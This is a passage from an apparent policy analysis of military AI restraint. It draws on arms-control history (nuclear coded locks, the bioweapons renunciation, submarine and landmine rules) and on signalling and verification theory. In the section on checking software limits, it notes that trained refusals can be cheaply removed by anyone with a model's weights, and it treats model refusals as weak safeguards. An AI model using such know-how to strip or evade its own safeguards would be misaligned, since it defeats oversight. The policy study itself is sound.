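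The method depends on the shelling being close to random. If Russian gunners avoided villages where they expected retaliation, for example, those villages might have had more insurgent attacks anyway, and shelling would look more effective than it was. Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009) questions whether the firing pattern was random. The rounding in Vietnam gives a cleaner comparison, because which side of a threshold a nearby hamlet fell on was mostly luck.

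The results may also differ because the researchers measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, which can fall in one place because insurgents have fled, run short of supplies or moved elsewhere to fight. Dell and Querubin also looked at politics and local government. People may be too frightened to support an attack next month but still refuse to cooperate with the government for years. In Afghanistan, places where coalition forces killed civilians had more insurgent violence in the long run, which suggests revenge.

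The scale of the violence may matter even more. Zhukov (2023) used data from Chechnya and many other conflicts to argue that low and moderate levels of government violence increase opposition, while extreme violence can suppress it by making recruitment impossible. On this account, Russian violence in Chechnya may have been extreme enough to suppress opposition, while US violence in many Vietnamese hamlets was not.

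This is an argument against slightly loosening the rules of an armed force that intends to obey the law of war. Under the looser rules, the force would kill enough extra civilians to help the enemy recruit, but it would not use the extreme violence that might break a rebellion. It could not lawfully copy the Russian practice, because firing at villages without a military target violates the rule of distinction.

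### How far the older results apply

Gaza is the closest modern parallel, since Hamas fights among civilians. But Lavender was meant to pick out individuals, whereas random shelling is not aimed at anyone in particular. Civilians who believe an army kills only militants have a reason to stay away from them. That reason weakens if the army misidentifies one person in ten and bombs those it identifies correctly with their families nearby, because keeping away no longer offers much safety. A more accurate system with tighter rules on civilian deaths could therefore have military value even if it proposed fewer targets.

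The algorithm used in Vietnam also shows the risk of relying on a computed score. Rounding simplified a table, but it also changed which hamlets the United States bombed. A high Lavender score could have had a similar effect if officers treated it as a final judgment. Dell and Querubin think their results suggest problems with relying on firepower against insurgents who live among civilians, as in the Middle East. They add that the research can't show whether winning over the population works better than staying out of a war altogether.

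The older research applies less well to the war with Iran, which was fought between states. The United States was not trying to govern Iranian villages or persuade their inhabitants to inform on insurgents. Civilian deaths could still increase Iranians' support for their government, or reduce support for the war in America and among its allies. Comparing villages would miss these effects because they occur across whole countries.

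Even in Gaza, the older studies address a slightly different question from the one commanders face. They compare places that an army bombed or shelled with places that it did not. A commander who is considering removing a check wants to know about the additional strikes that the check would have stopped or delayed. Those strikes could be worse than average because the evidence for them is weaker, or better than average if the check mostly lets fleeting targets escape.

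An armed force could use its own records to test whether looser targeting rules bring military gains. It would need to log whether AI proposed each target, how long officers reviewed it and what the strike hit, then compare quick approvals with slow ones for similar targets. The US military does not seem ready to do this. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

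## What the history of arms control shows

Governments have limited their own weapons many times, sometimes alone and sometimes by treaty, and we can often tell by now what they lost as a result. The closest parallel to a built-in constraint on military AI is a coded lock that American engineers began putting into nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. The lock constrained only the United States, and American commanders resisted it because they feared it would make their weapons less ready for war.

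### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The lock is called a permissive action link, or PAL. According to War on the Rocks, the warhead will not arm until someone enters the correct code, so soldiers can move and guard the weapon without being able to set it off. The earliest version was a mechanical lock with a three-digit combination. Later ones take codes of up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon so that trying to bypass it would ruin the weapon instead of arming it.

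Separate devices guard against accidents. For example, a sensor can keep a missile's warhead unarmed until it detects the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. The 1961 crash of a B-52 bomber near Goldsboro, North Carolina, triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the plane's two nuclear bombs.

The United States originally developed permissive action links (PALs) because its nuclear weapons were stationed on allied bases. By one account, inspectors at a German airfield found an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons, ready to take off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

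The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. As War on the Rocks summarizes it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. A lock helps with "never" but can interfere with "always", since a crew that doesn't receive the code can't carry out a genuine order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they thought readiness mattered more. Officials renamed the lock from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, hoping a less restrictive name would appease the military.

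The Joint Chiefs turned out to be partly wrong. With locks in place, commanders could spread their weapons among more sites in a crisis without giving local troops the power to use them, which made the weapons harder to destroy or capture. A single weapon might be slightly slower to fire, but more of the force would survive an attack. This freedom to disperse weapons eventually won the military over. A drone that can't leave its assigned square gives a commander a similar benefit.

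Adoption of PALs was still slow. When two NATO allies, probably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller American nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to take the weapons. It took another two years to finish installing the locks. The Navy left most of its weapons without them, because a submarine may be unable to receive a code and foreign troops have no access to the submarine. Launching its missiles instead required several keys and most of the crew to take part.

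### The code of eight zeros

According to a popular story, the Air Force defeated its own safeguard by setting the unlock code for its missiles to 00000000. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said this was true of the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos, from 1962 to 1977. But the military told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

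Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the eight code switches in a launch control centre were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for replacing the zeros with a secret code before firing. A crew member turned another switch, and the panel transmitted whatever code it showed. The March 1978 checklist did include a step for inserting an unlock code. A declassified Air Force history explains that the service had to remove the code from the control centre to end the centre's "independent launch capability".

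These documents strongly support Blair's account, although the panel was in the control centre, not a PAL inside a warhead. For about 15 years, the crews had the code they were supposed to receive only with an order. The main protection was a rule that two people had to watch each other, which Blair says crew members often broke by sleeping on duty.

The Air Force changed the system to save money. It planned to employ fewer crews and let one member of each pair nap during a shift, so it needed a technical safeguard for when only one was awake. As with the dispersal of weapons in Europe, officers accepted a real lock once it let them do something they wanted.

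Nobody has ever ordered the use of a locked nuclear weapon in war, so the "always" half of the dilemma, that a weapon must work whenever its use is ordered, remains untested. The locks protected the United States from accidents with its own weapons and from theft, so it benefited from them whether or not the Soviet Union had any.

A PAL checks only whether someone has entered the right code, and it responds the same way every time. A drone's boundary can work like that, but a language model's trained refusals depend on wording and sometimes on settings. The government also holds the codes to its own warheads. If the manufacturer held them, it would have the kind of veto that Hegseth complains about. Nor does a PAL stop a president from giving a terrible order, which is closer to what worries Amodei. The story of the zeros also suggests that users may neutralise a built-in limit they find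 inconvenient, and that outsiders may not find out for decades.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. American scientists had worked on them for 25 years, and according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, he ended the programme just as it had succeeded. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and kept only its research on defences.

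In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how American and Soviet negotiators later removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme became by far the largest and most sophisticated in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within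 a year of receiving an order.

The United States formally accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme (State Department, 2020). Much better evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times in little more than a year. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but denied that it existed. His successor Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the officers who ran it in place. Talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. In its compliance report for 2025, the State Department (2025) still gave Russia a separate entry on biological weapons.

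The United States seems to have lost little by keeping its promise to give up biological weapons, though it is hard to imagine a rival taking fuller advantage of a limit than the Soviet Union did. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Soviet bombers could not have delivered the germs to any part of the American mainland except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. No war broke out in which the imbalance could matter, which was partly luck. In such a war, NATO troops could have faced a weapon that their own side had given up. But an American stockpile would not have made those troops immune, and the United States continued the defensive research that might have protected them.

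Ending the programme may even have denied the Soviet Union some help. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed earlier American work, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons.

The United States also undermined its own signal. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that an offensive programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971 and ended it by the middle of that year.

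The effect of this deception is uncertain. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in a 2012 book that it may have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since the Soviet Union might have violated the convention anyway but expanded its anthrax work because of the false reports.

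Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons is a good precedent for giving up a weapon that a force can do without. It applies poorly to much of military AI. Ukraine, for example, has no equivalent of the US nuclear arsenal to fall back on if it gives up drones that guide themselves through jamming. The precedent is more relevant to a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, since a country that accepts the ban keeps the weapons and loses only an unusual way of firing them.

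Some smaller acts of one-sided restraint turned out better. In 1972, the United States renounced the hostile use of environmental modification, such as geo-engineering, and a treaty banning it followed in 1977. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count that treaty as a success. In another case they describe, Germany protected its own soldiers by withdrawing its sawback bayonet during the First World War, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one.

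### Limits that states broke or abandoned

Under the traditional law of the sea, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to warn the crew and get them to safety. The London Protocol of 1936 reaffirmed that submarines had to follow the same rule. To comply, a submarine had to surface, which gave up its main advantage and exposed it to ramming, even by a merchant ship. It also had no room for another ship's crew.

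In the First World War, German submarines at first mostly obeyed the rule that they warn merchant ships before attacking. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so giving a warning became very dangerous. In January 1917, Germany declared that its submarines would attack without restriction. The United States broke off relations within days and declared war in April. The rule had handicapped Germany, but abandoning it helped bring a powerful new enemy into the war.

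The Second World War followed a similar course, but much faster. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his navy to obey the rule. Britain again armed its merchant ships, which could also report a submarine's position by radio, and within weeks Germany was allowing some attacks without warning. The US Navy ignored the rule from the start, ordering unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

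Requiring a pilot to steer a drone until impact would repeat the mistake of the submarine rule. An army under pressure would probably ignore the requirement because it would take away what makes the drone useful near a jammer. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could instead have agreed to use submarines only against warships. The equivalent for drones is a rule about which targets they may attack, which a pilot can often apply before the link fails.

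The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 lasted much longer. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries were not at war with each other, and both could keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so the ban was fairly easy to tolerate.

China had not signed the treaty, however, and was free to build the missiles that the other two had given up. Russia complained about this in 2007, and American strategists came to share the concern. By 2012, Russia had tested missiles that the treaty prohibited, and it secretly built and deployed one of them, the SSC-8, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. The United States withdrew in 2019, officially because of the violation. But China's freedom to build these missiles had also made the treaty less valuable to both members, and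 it is difficult to say which mattered more.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. An American official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep to its limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026). Scharre and Lamberth had warned that China's nuclear build-up could make further reductions harder. An agreement on military AI between Washington and Beijing could face a similar problem because it would not bind Russia.

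The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the nearest precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a mine explodes when somebody comes near it, without anyone deciding to attack. Campaigners persuaded 122 states to sign the ban in 1997, after an earlier agreement that merely regulated mines had failed. By 2022, 164 states had joined, and governments had given up or destroyed more than 53 million mines. But Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Russian forces used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine in the first months of the 2022 invasion, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Scharre and Lamberth cite.

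In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defended the region. Finland, which has a longer border with Russia than any other NATO member, also decided to leave. All five gave formal notice that year and said they would continue to protect civilians under the law of war. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice ends must stay until the war is over, so a country that fears invasion has to give notice at least six months before a war starts.

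None of the five has had to fight without mines, so the handicap they feared is still hypothetical. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many governments joined in the calm after the Cold War because they were giving up weapons they weren't using. The treaty was little burden to these governments until a neighbour that had never accepted it became more threatening.

Japan is the extreme example. Its rulers brought gun production under government control in 1607 and then ordered so few guns that the weapon almost disappeared from warfare. In some years, they bought no more than a few dozen large guns for a country with half a million samurai. For two and a half centuries this did no obvious harm, because Japan had no dangerous neighbours and few internal revolts. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with guns that fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannons were over 200 years old and fired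 shot of six to eight pounds. Japan had to open its ports on American terms, but it became a major military power by the end of the century.

### Limits that held

In the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers seemed close to reaching the battlefield. In 1995, states agreed to ban lasers "specifically designed" for that purpose. Many armed forces could build such a weapon, but Scharre and Lamberth knew of none that had fielded one by 2022. States gave up little, because their armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy only temporarily. The ban is defined by the weapon's intended purpose, so a new kind of laser doesn't make it obsolete.

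More surprisingly, armies didn't use gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Governments had banned gas-filled projectiles in 1899, but in 1915 Germany opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine near Ypres and argued that canisters weren't projectiles. By the end of the First World War, the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Governments agreed to a new ban in 1925, but many states reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, and by 1939 all the major powers had stockpiles.

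Apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, the belligerents of the Second World War did not use gas in battle in Europe, even though they destroyed one another's cities. They knew from experience that gas did little against troops with masks, and they expected the enemy to reply in kind. Without that fear, Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany used it to murder people in the Holocaust.

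The same governments also tried to spare cities from bombing, and failed. Britain, France and Germany agreed in 1939 not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Polish cities almost at once, since Poland could barely retaliate, but Germany and Britain were more careful with each other for months. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and both sides abandoned their restraint.

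Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference using the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies who can't negotiate need an obvious line that both will recognise. "No gas" is such a line, whereas bombing factories but not the houses around them is a matter of degree, and bombers in 1940 could not aim well enough to do it. Leaders could also keep gas in storage under central control, but bomber crews flew every night and could make a mistake on any raid.

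Hill and Gerras argue that governments should build a weapon before they agree on limits. They could cite poison gas as support, since each side's stockpile deterred the other. The ban on blinding lasers counts against making their view a general rule, because states agreed to it before anybody had the weapon, so no army had to give up something it already relied on.

### Why some agreements succeed

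In a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Scharre and Lamberth sort the causes of successful arms control into two groups. The first determines how much states want to limit a weapon. States weigh its military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a war or upsetting the political order. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states that have them keep them because nothing else is as powerful.

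The second group determines whether a limit can work:

- States must be able to tell clearly what the agreement allows.
- Their forces must be able to obey it in the conditions of a real war.
- Each side must have some way of knowing whether the others comply, though this need not be a formal inspection.
- The fewer states an agreement needs, the better its chances.

They find that legal status makes little difference to whether arms control succeeds. States have broken binding treaties, and the United States and the Soviet Union avoided an arms race in neutron bombs without any agreement. Complicated rules can last between two countries in peacetime, as the INF treaty's did for years, but they tend to fail in battle.

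This account fits the cases well, partly because Scharre and Lamberth derived it from them. Gas had some military value, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and aim. That value is easier to overlook now that armies have chosen not to use gas. Expanding bullets are even harder for the account to explain. Police prefer them because they stop a person more reliably, yet armies have largely kept to the 1899 ban on using them in war. States will evidently give up some advantage for a clear and familiar rule, but the history doesn't show how much.

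Scharre and Lamberth apply their criteria mostly to AI in general. They think banning all military AI would be like trying to ban industrialisation in the nineteenth century. Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject, but the prospects for arms control there also vary greatly depending on the exact limit.

| Possible limit | What a force would give up | How clear the line is | Nearest precedent |
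|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons of any kind | A great deal, including automatic defences against missiles | Poor, because governments disagree about the definition | Russia's proposal in 1899 to ban submarines, which other states rejected |
| A person steers every weapon until impact | Most hits near a jammer | Good | The submarine rules of 1936, which collapsed in war |
| A person chooses every target | Little when the link works, more when it fails early | Fair, but a swarm can blur it | The attempts to limit bombing to military targets |
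| No autonomous weapons that target people | Uncertain, and probably growing | Fair, though vehicles have people inside | The landmine ban, which major powers never joined |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Very little | Good | The ban on blinding lasers |

The ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions does best on almost every criterion. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so few would need to agree, and all of them have reason to fear an accidental launch. Its main weakness is that rivals could not easily check each other's software.

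A ban on all autonomous weapons has the worst prospects. Armed forces already depend on automatic missile defences. If the ban also covered terminal guidance, Ukraine would have to accept a much lower hit rate in the middle of a war while trusting Russia to do the same. The parts for autonomous weapons are also cheap and widely available, so dozens of states and many militias would have to comply for the ban to work.

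The ban on weapons that target people is harder to judge. Many people find the idea of a machine hunting human beings repellent, which makes a limit more attractive, and states could keep their missile defences. But if drones take over more of the infantry's work, these weapons will become more valuable, and states that border a hostile power may come to regard the ban as Finland and Poland now regard the landmine treaty. States would therefore find it easier to agree before their forces depend on such weapons, although they would not yet know how much they were giving up.

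Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they describe a weapon's purpose than when they describe its technology. In 1868, governments banned exploding bullets weighing less than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire small explosive rounds at equipment, which violates the rule as written, but they still generally avoid bullets meant to explode inside a person. A rule against "weapons designed to find and kill people without a human decision" would probably outlast one that listed particular sensors or algorithms.

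Gas also remained unused because leaders kept it from troops who might release it by mistake or in anger. Autonomous drones will be spread among thousands of small units, which makes their use much harder to control. A government could borrow from the PAL by putting a coded lock on its drones' fully autonomous mode and sending out the code only if an enemy used such weapons first. That would preserve the threat of retaliation without leaving the decision to each unit. But soldiers who assemble their own cheap drones could leave the lock out, and a commander who expected jamming would want the code at the front before the fighting began, as the Minuteman crews had theirs.

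## Whether rivals can see a restraint and whether they return it

A coded lock on a drone's autonomous mode could stop soldiers from using that mode without permission, but an enemy looking at the drone couldn't tell whether it had the lock. Some limits help a force even if nobody else knows about them. But to calm a rival, or persuade it to accept the same limit, a government has to convince the rival that the limit exists and will last.

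### Signals that cost something

A government can easily promise that a person will always decide when its weapons kill, even if it plans to break that promise. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make such messages more believable. A government sinks costs when it takes on an expense it can't recover, such as mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes breaking its word harmful to itself, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning.

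Sunk costs are informative only if a sincere government will accept larger ones than an insincere government would. Suppose a government that means to keep a limit gains 10 points from reassuring its rival, while one that means to cheat gains six. Scrapping a drone factory worth eight points to either government would be convincing, because only the sincere one would do it. But if the insincere government gained 20 points by putting its rival off guard, it would scrap the factory too, and the rival would learn nothing.

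Tying hands can restrain even a government that would otherwise cheat, because it changes what the government will want to do later. If breaking the promise would bring benefits worth 20 points but lose votes and alliances worth 25, the government has no reason to break it. Fearon was mainly interested in threats, and in his model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Promises of restraint have a different drawback, because a government that can't easily drop a limit may be stuck with it after its enemy cheats.

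Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They added two kinds of cost from the work of the political scientist Kai Quek. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example for military AI |
|---|---|---|
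| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Scrapping a factory for autonomous weapons |
| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would enforce |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Employing extra operators every year to approve strikes |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving valuable assets with a neutral country until a set date |

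One of CSET's examples of a costly signal was Anthropic's decision to give up an early lead by holding back Claude until another company had released a similar product. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's clause in 2026 was also a costly signal, but it revealed a company's intentions rather than the US government's. A Chinese official who watched Hegseth punish Anthropic would have learned that the government did not want the company's limits.

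### What "Demonstrating Restraint" proposes

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a much harder case than a limit on drones. In their scenario, rivals fear that the United States will soon have AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, and are tempted to attack first. The United States would then want to prove that it would not use such an advantage to "trample" them.

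Two problems make this difficult. A penalty that looks large today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The government could also change its policy, because officials leave and their successors may want different things. The Pentagon moved from its 2022 Responsible AI strategy to Hegseth's memorandum in less than four years, even though no decisive new weapon was at stake.

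Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model to this situation. State A knows whether it is aggressive, but State B doesn't. State A sends a signal, and State B decides whether to attack. If State B doesn't attack, State A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive State A would gain *V* by exploiting the advantage but lose *m* for breaking its promise, so it holds back only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.

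If the penalty is that large, State B is safe whichever kind of state it faces. If it is smaller, an aggressive state can make the promise, wait until it has the advantage and then break its word. State B usually can't use the promise to tell the two kinds of state apart, because an aggressive state that stayed silent would risk being attacked. It therefore does better to make the same promise as a restrained state, unless it would rather fight early than gain the advantage and not use it.

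Sunk and instalment costs work badly here because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack. Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make breaking the promise expensive or impossible. They rate the more practical ones roughly as follows.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | It gives some evidence of intentions and helps both sides negotiate stronger measures | Talk is cheap, and intentions may change |
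| Respect for sovereignty in the documents that define a model's behaviour | Models might refuse to help attack another state | Training cannot guarantee refusals |
| Chips that prevent certain AI capabilities | The hardware would enforce the limit | The technology may take several years, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Rivals might trust the people in charge | Rivals may not notice, and power may change the officials |
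| Public rules for changing a model's limits | Officials would find it harder to remove a limit quietly | The added political cost is small |
| More congressional oversight of secret weapons and first strikes | Leaders would pay a higher political price for an attack | Loopholes are likely, and new rules could hint at new weapons |

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. They also suggest revising Directive 3000.09 as a signal, but warn that a rival could conclude from the revision that Washington knows about new AI capabilities. A rival could misread Trump's June order to update the directive in the same way, especially while any new text remains unpublished.

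They describe three stronger measures as speculative:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. But a sufficiently powerful United States might seize the chips back.
- It could build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The owner might trick such a weapon into detecting an attack that never happened, or an enemy might hide a real one from it. Shields would also reassure nobody if they made up only a small part of the arsenal.
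- An automatic system could cut the power to key military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a faintly similar feature, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a false alarm could disable the country's defences.

No American government seems likely to accept these soon, and Patell and Guest don't claim that it should. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it, since modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. They leave open how other countries could make similar promises, whether rivals would use the process to extract unreasonable concessions, and whether a balance of AI power would prevent war better.

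A limit on drones or targeting software should usually be easier to make believable. A country that broke it would gain much less than world domination, so a smaller penalty could outweigh the gain. But an army could break many of these limits in secret, and voters and allies can't punish a violation they don't know about.

### Why software limits are hard to check

A drone that waits for an operator to choose its target and one that chooses for itself may differ only in a software setting. A government could show inspectors the first version and install the other the night before a war.

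Trained refusals have the same weakness. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove much of this training. A rival would need to know that the model had the right limits, that nobody had changed it since the inspection, and that the government had no secret models without those limits. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

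A rule about human judgement is even harder to check. Records could show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer thought about the target. Published policy gives a rival only limited assurance, because the Pentagon can waive Directive 3000.09 and a future administration can rewrite it.

Inspections thorough enough to solve these problems could reveal so much that they endanger the inspected state's security. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that sometimes no level of access is both enough to prove compliance and safe for the state that grants it. They find evidence of this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

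Suppose an agreement to limit drones would save each side 10 points. A side that cheats gains 8 points if nobody notices but loses 12 if the other side catches it. A side then gains on average by cheating unless inspectors have at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. Inspections that thorough might help the enemy defeat the drones. The agreement is still worthwhile if this does 6 points of damage to each side, but both are better off without it if the damage is 15 points.

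Inspecting military AI may often reveal how to defeat or copy it. If inspectors can learn from a drone's software how it selects targets, an enemy can use the same information to build decoys. An inspector who examines a language model closely enough to find hidden behaviour might learn how to copy the model. States have counted one another's missiles for decades without learning nearly as much about how to defeat them.

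### Ways to check without seeing everything

One answer is to choose limits with simpler mechanisms. Patell and Guest point out that a weapon confined to a geographical area only has to determine its location, while one that may fire only in self-defence has to detect whether a war has begun. The drone confined to a five-kilometre square would therefore be easier to explain to a rival, who could sometimes check its movements by radar. But the boundary is still software, so the drone staying inside it in peacetime would not prove that the limit would hold in war.

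In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep records of their engagements and give an international body a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file would produce a different code. If someone later alleged a violation, the government could show investigators the record of that engagement and keep the rest secret. The investigators could use the hash to check that nobody had altered the record. But a government could still falsify a record before calculating its hash, or leave an engagement out.

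Once a war has started, an army that recovers an enemy drone can also examine its computer and perhaps its software. This may show that the drone could choose a target by itself, but it usually will not show whether an operator chose its last target.

The more tempting it is to break a limit, the more checking it needs. A state gives up very little by promising not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so rivals have some reason to believe the promise even without inspections. A promise that a person will choose every drone's target needs stronger evidence, especially when jamming makes it hard to keep.

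### China's narrow ban

In April 2018, China told the UN that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In a position paper that month, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
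- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn by themselves and expand their abilities in ways people did not expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, the definition excludes any weapon with an off switch, as well as a drone that searches for tanks by itself and ignores everything else. Few commanders would want a weapon that met the whole definition, since it could attack their own troops and they couldn't stop it. China would therefore give up almost nothing under such a ban, so its support is little evidence of its intentions. In 2022, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" weapons with these characteristics and to regulate "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control.

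China already had weapons outside the definition. In the 1990s it bought Israel's Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and attacks radars when it detects their signals. It later built a similar weapon, the ASN-301. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater vehicles and four-legged robots. Spectators could see that China is investing in such machines, but could not tell how much they do without an operator.

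Chinese military writers have their own reasons for caution. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI in war. The writers saw serious obstacles, including shortages of good military data and weaknesses in sensors and communications networks. Some doubted that commanders could trust or control systems whose decisions they could not explain.

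These worries make it plausible that China would accept limits that prevent failures, whether or not the United States goes first. They are weaker evidence that China would hold back a weapon that worked, since engineers can fix unreliable weapons. Authoritarian rulers may also want weapons that can't mutiny, as Hill and Gerras predict, though rulers who worry about controlling their armies have reason to worry about controlling these weapons too.

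### Russia's opposition and its drones

Russia has been more openly hostile to new rules. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 countries supported. At this November's UN arms conference, Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia also cited its earlier argument that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

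In Ukraine, Russia is moving towards more autonomous drones. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian specialists found that it carried a Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia processor. The agency has an interest in exposing foreign suppliers, and it described what the drone could do, not how often it chose a target without an operator.

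Russia's conduct suggests that a country at war won't wait for new rules before it uses a technology that raises its hit rate. It doesn't show whether Russia would have returned restraint, because Ukraine was also putting terminal guidance on its drones, and jamming gave both armies a strong reason to do so. The United States hasn't offered Russia a clear limit to match either, because Directive 3000.09 bans no weapon.

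### The summit in Spain

Since 2023, governments have met outside the UN at summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration of 20 principles, Reuters reported. This time the United States, like China, did not endorse it. The declaration was not legally binding, so both countries declined even a fairly small commitment. This offers little support for the expectation that America's earlier backing would bring China along, though the two countries may have had different reasons for not endorsing it.

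### The UN conference in Geneva

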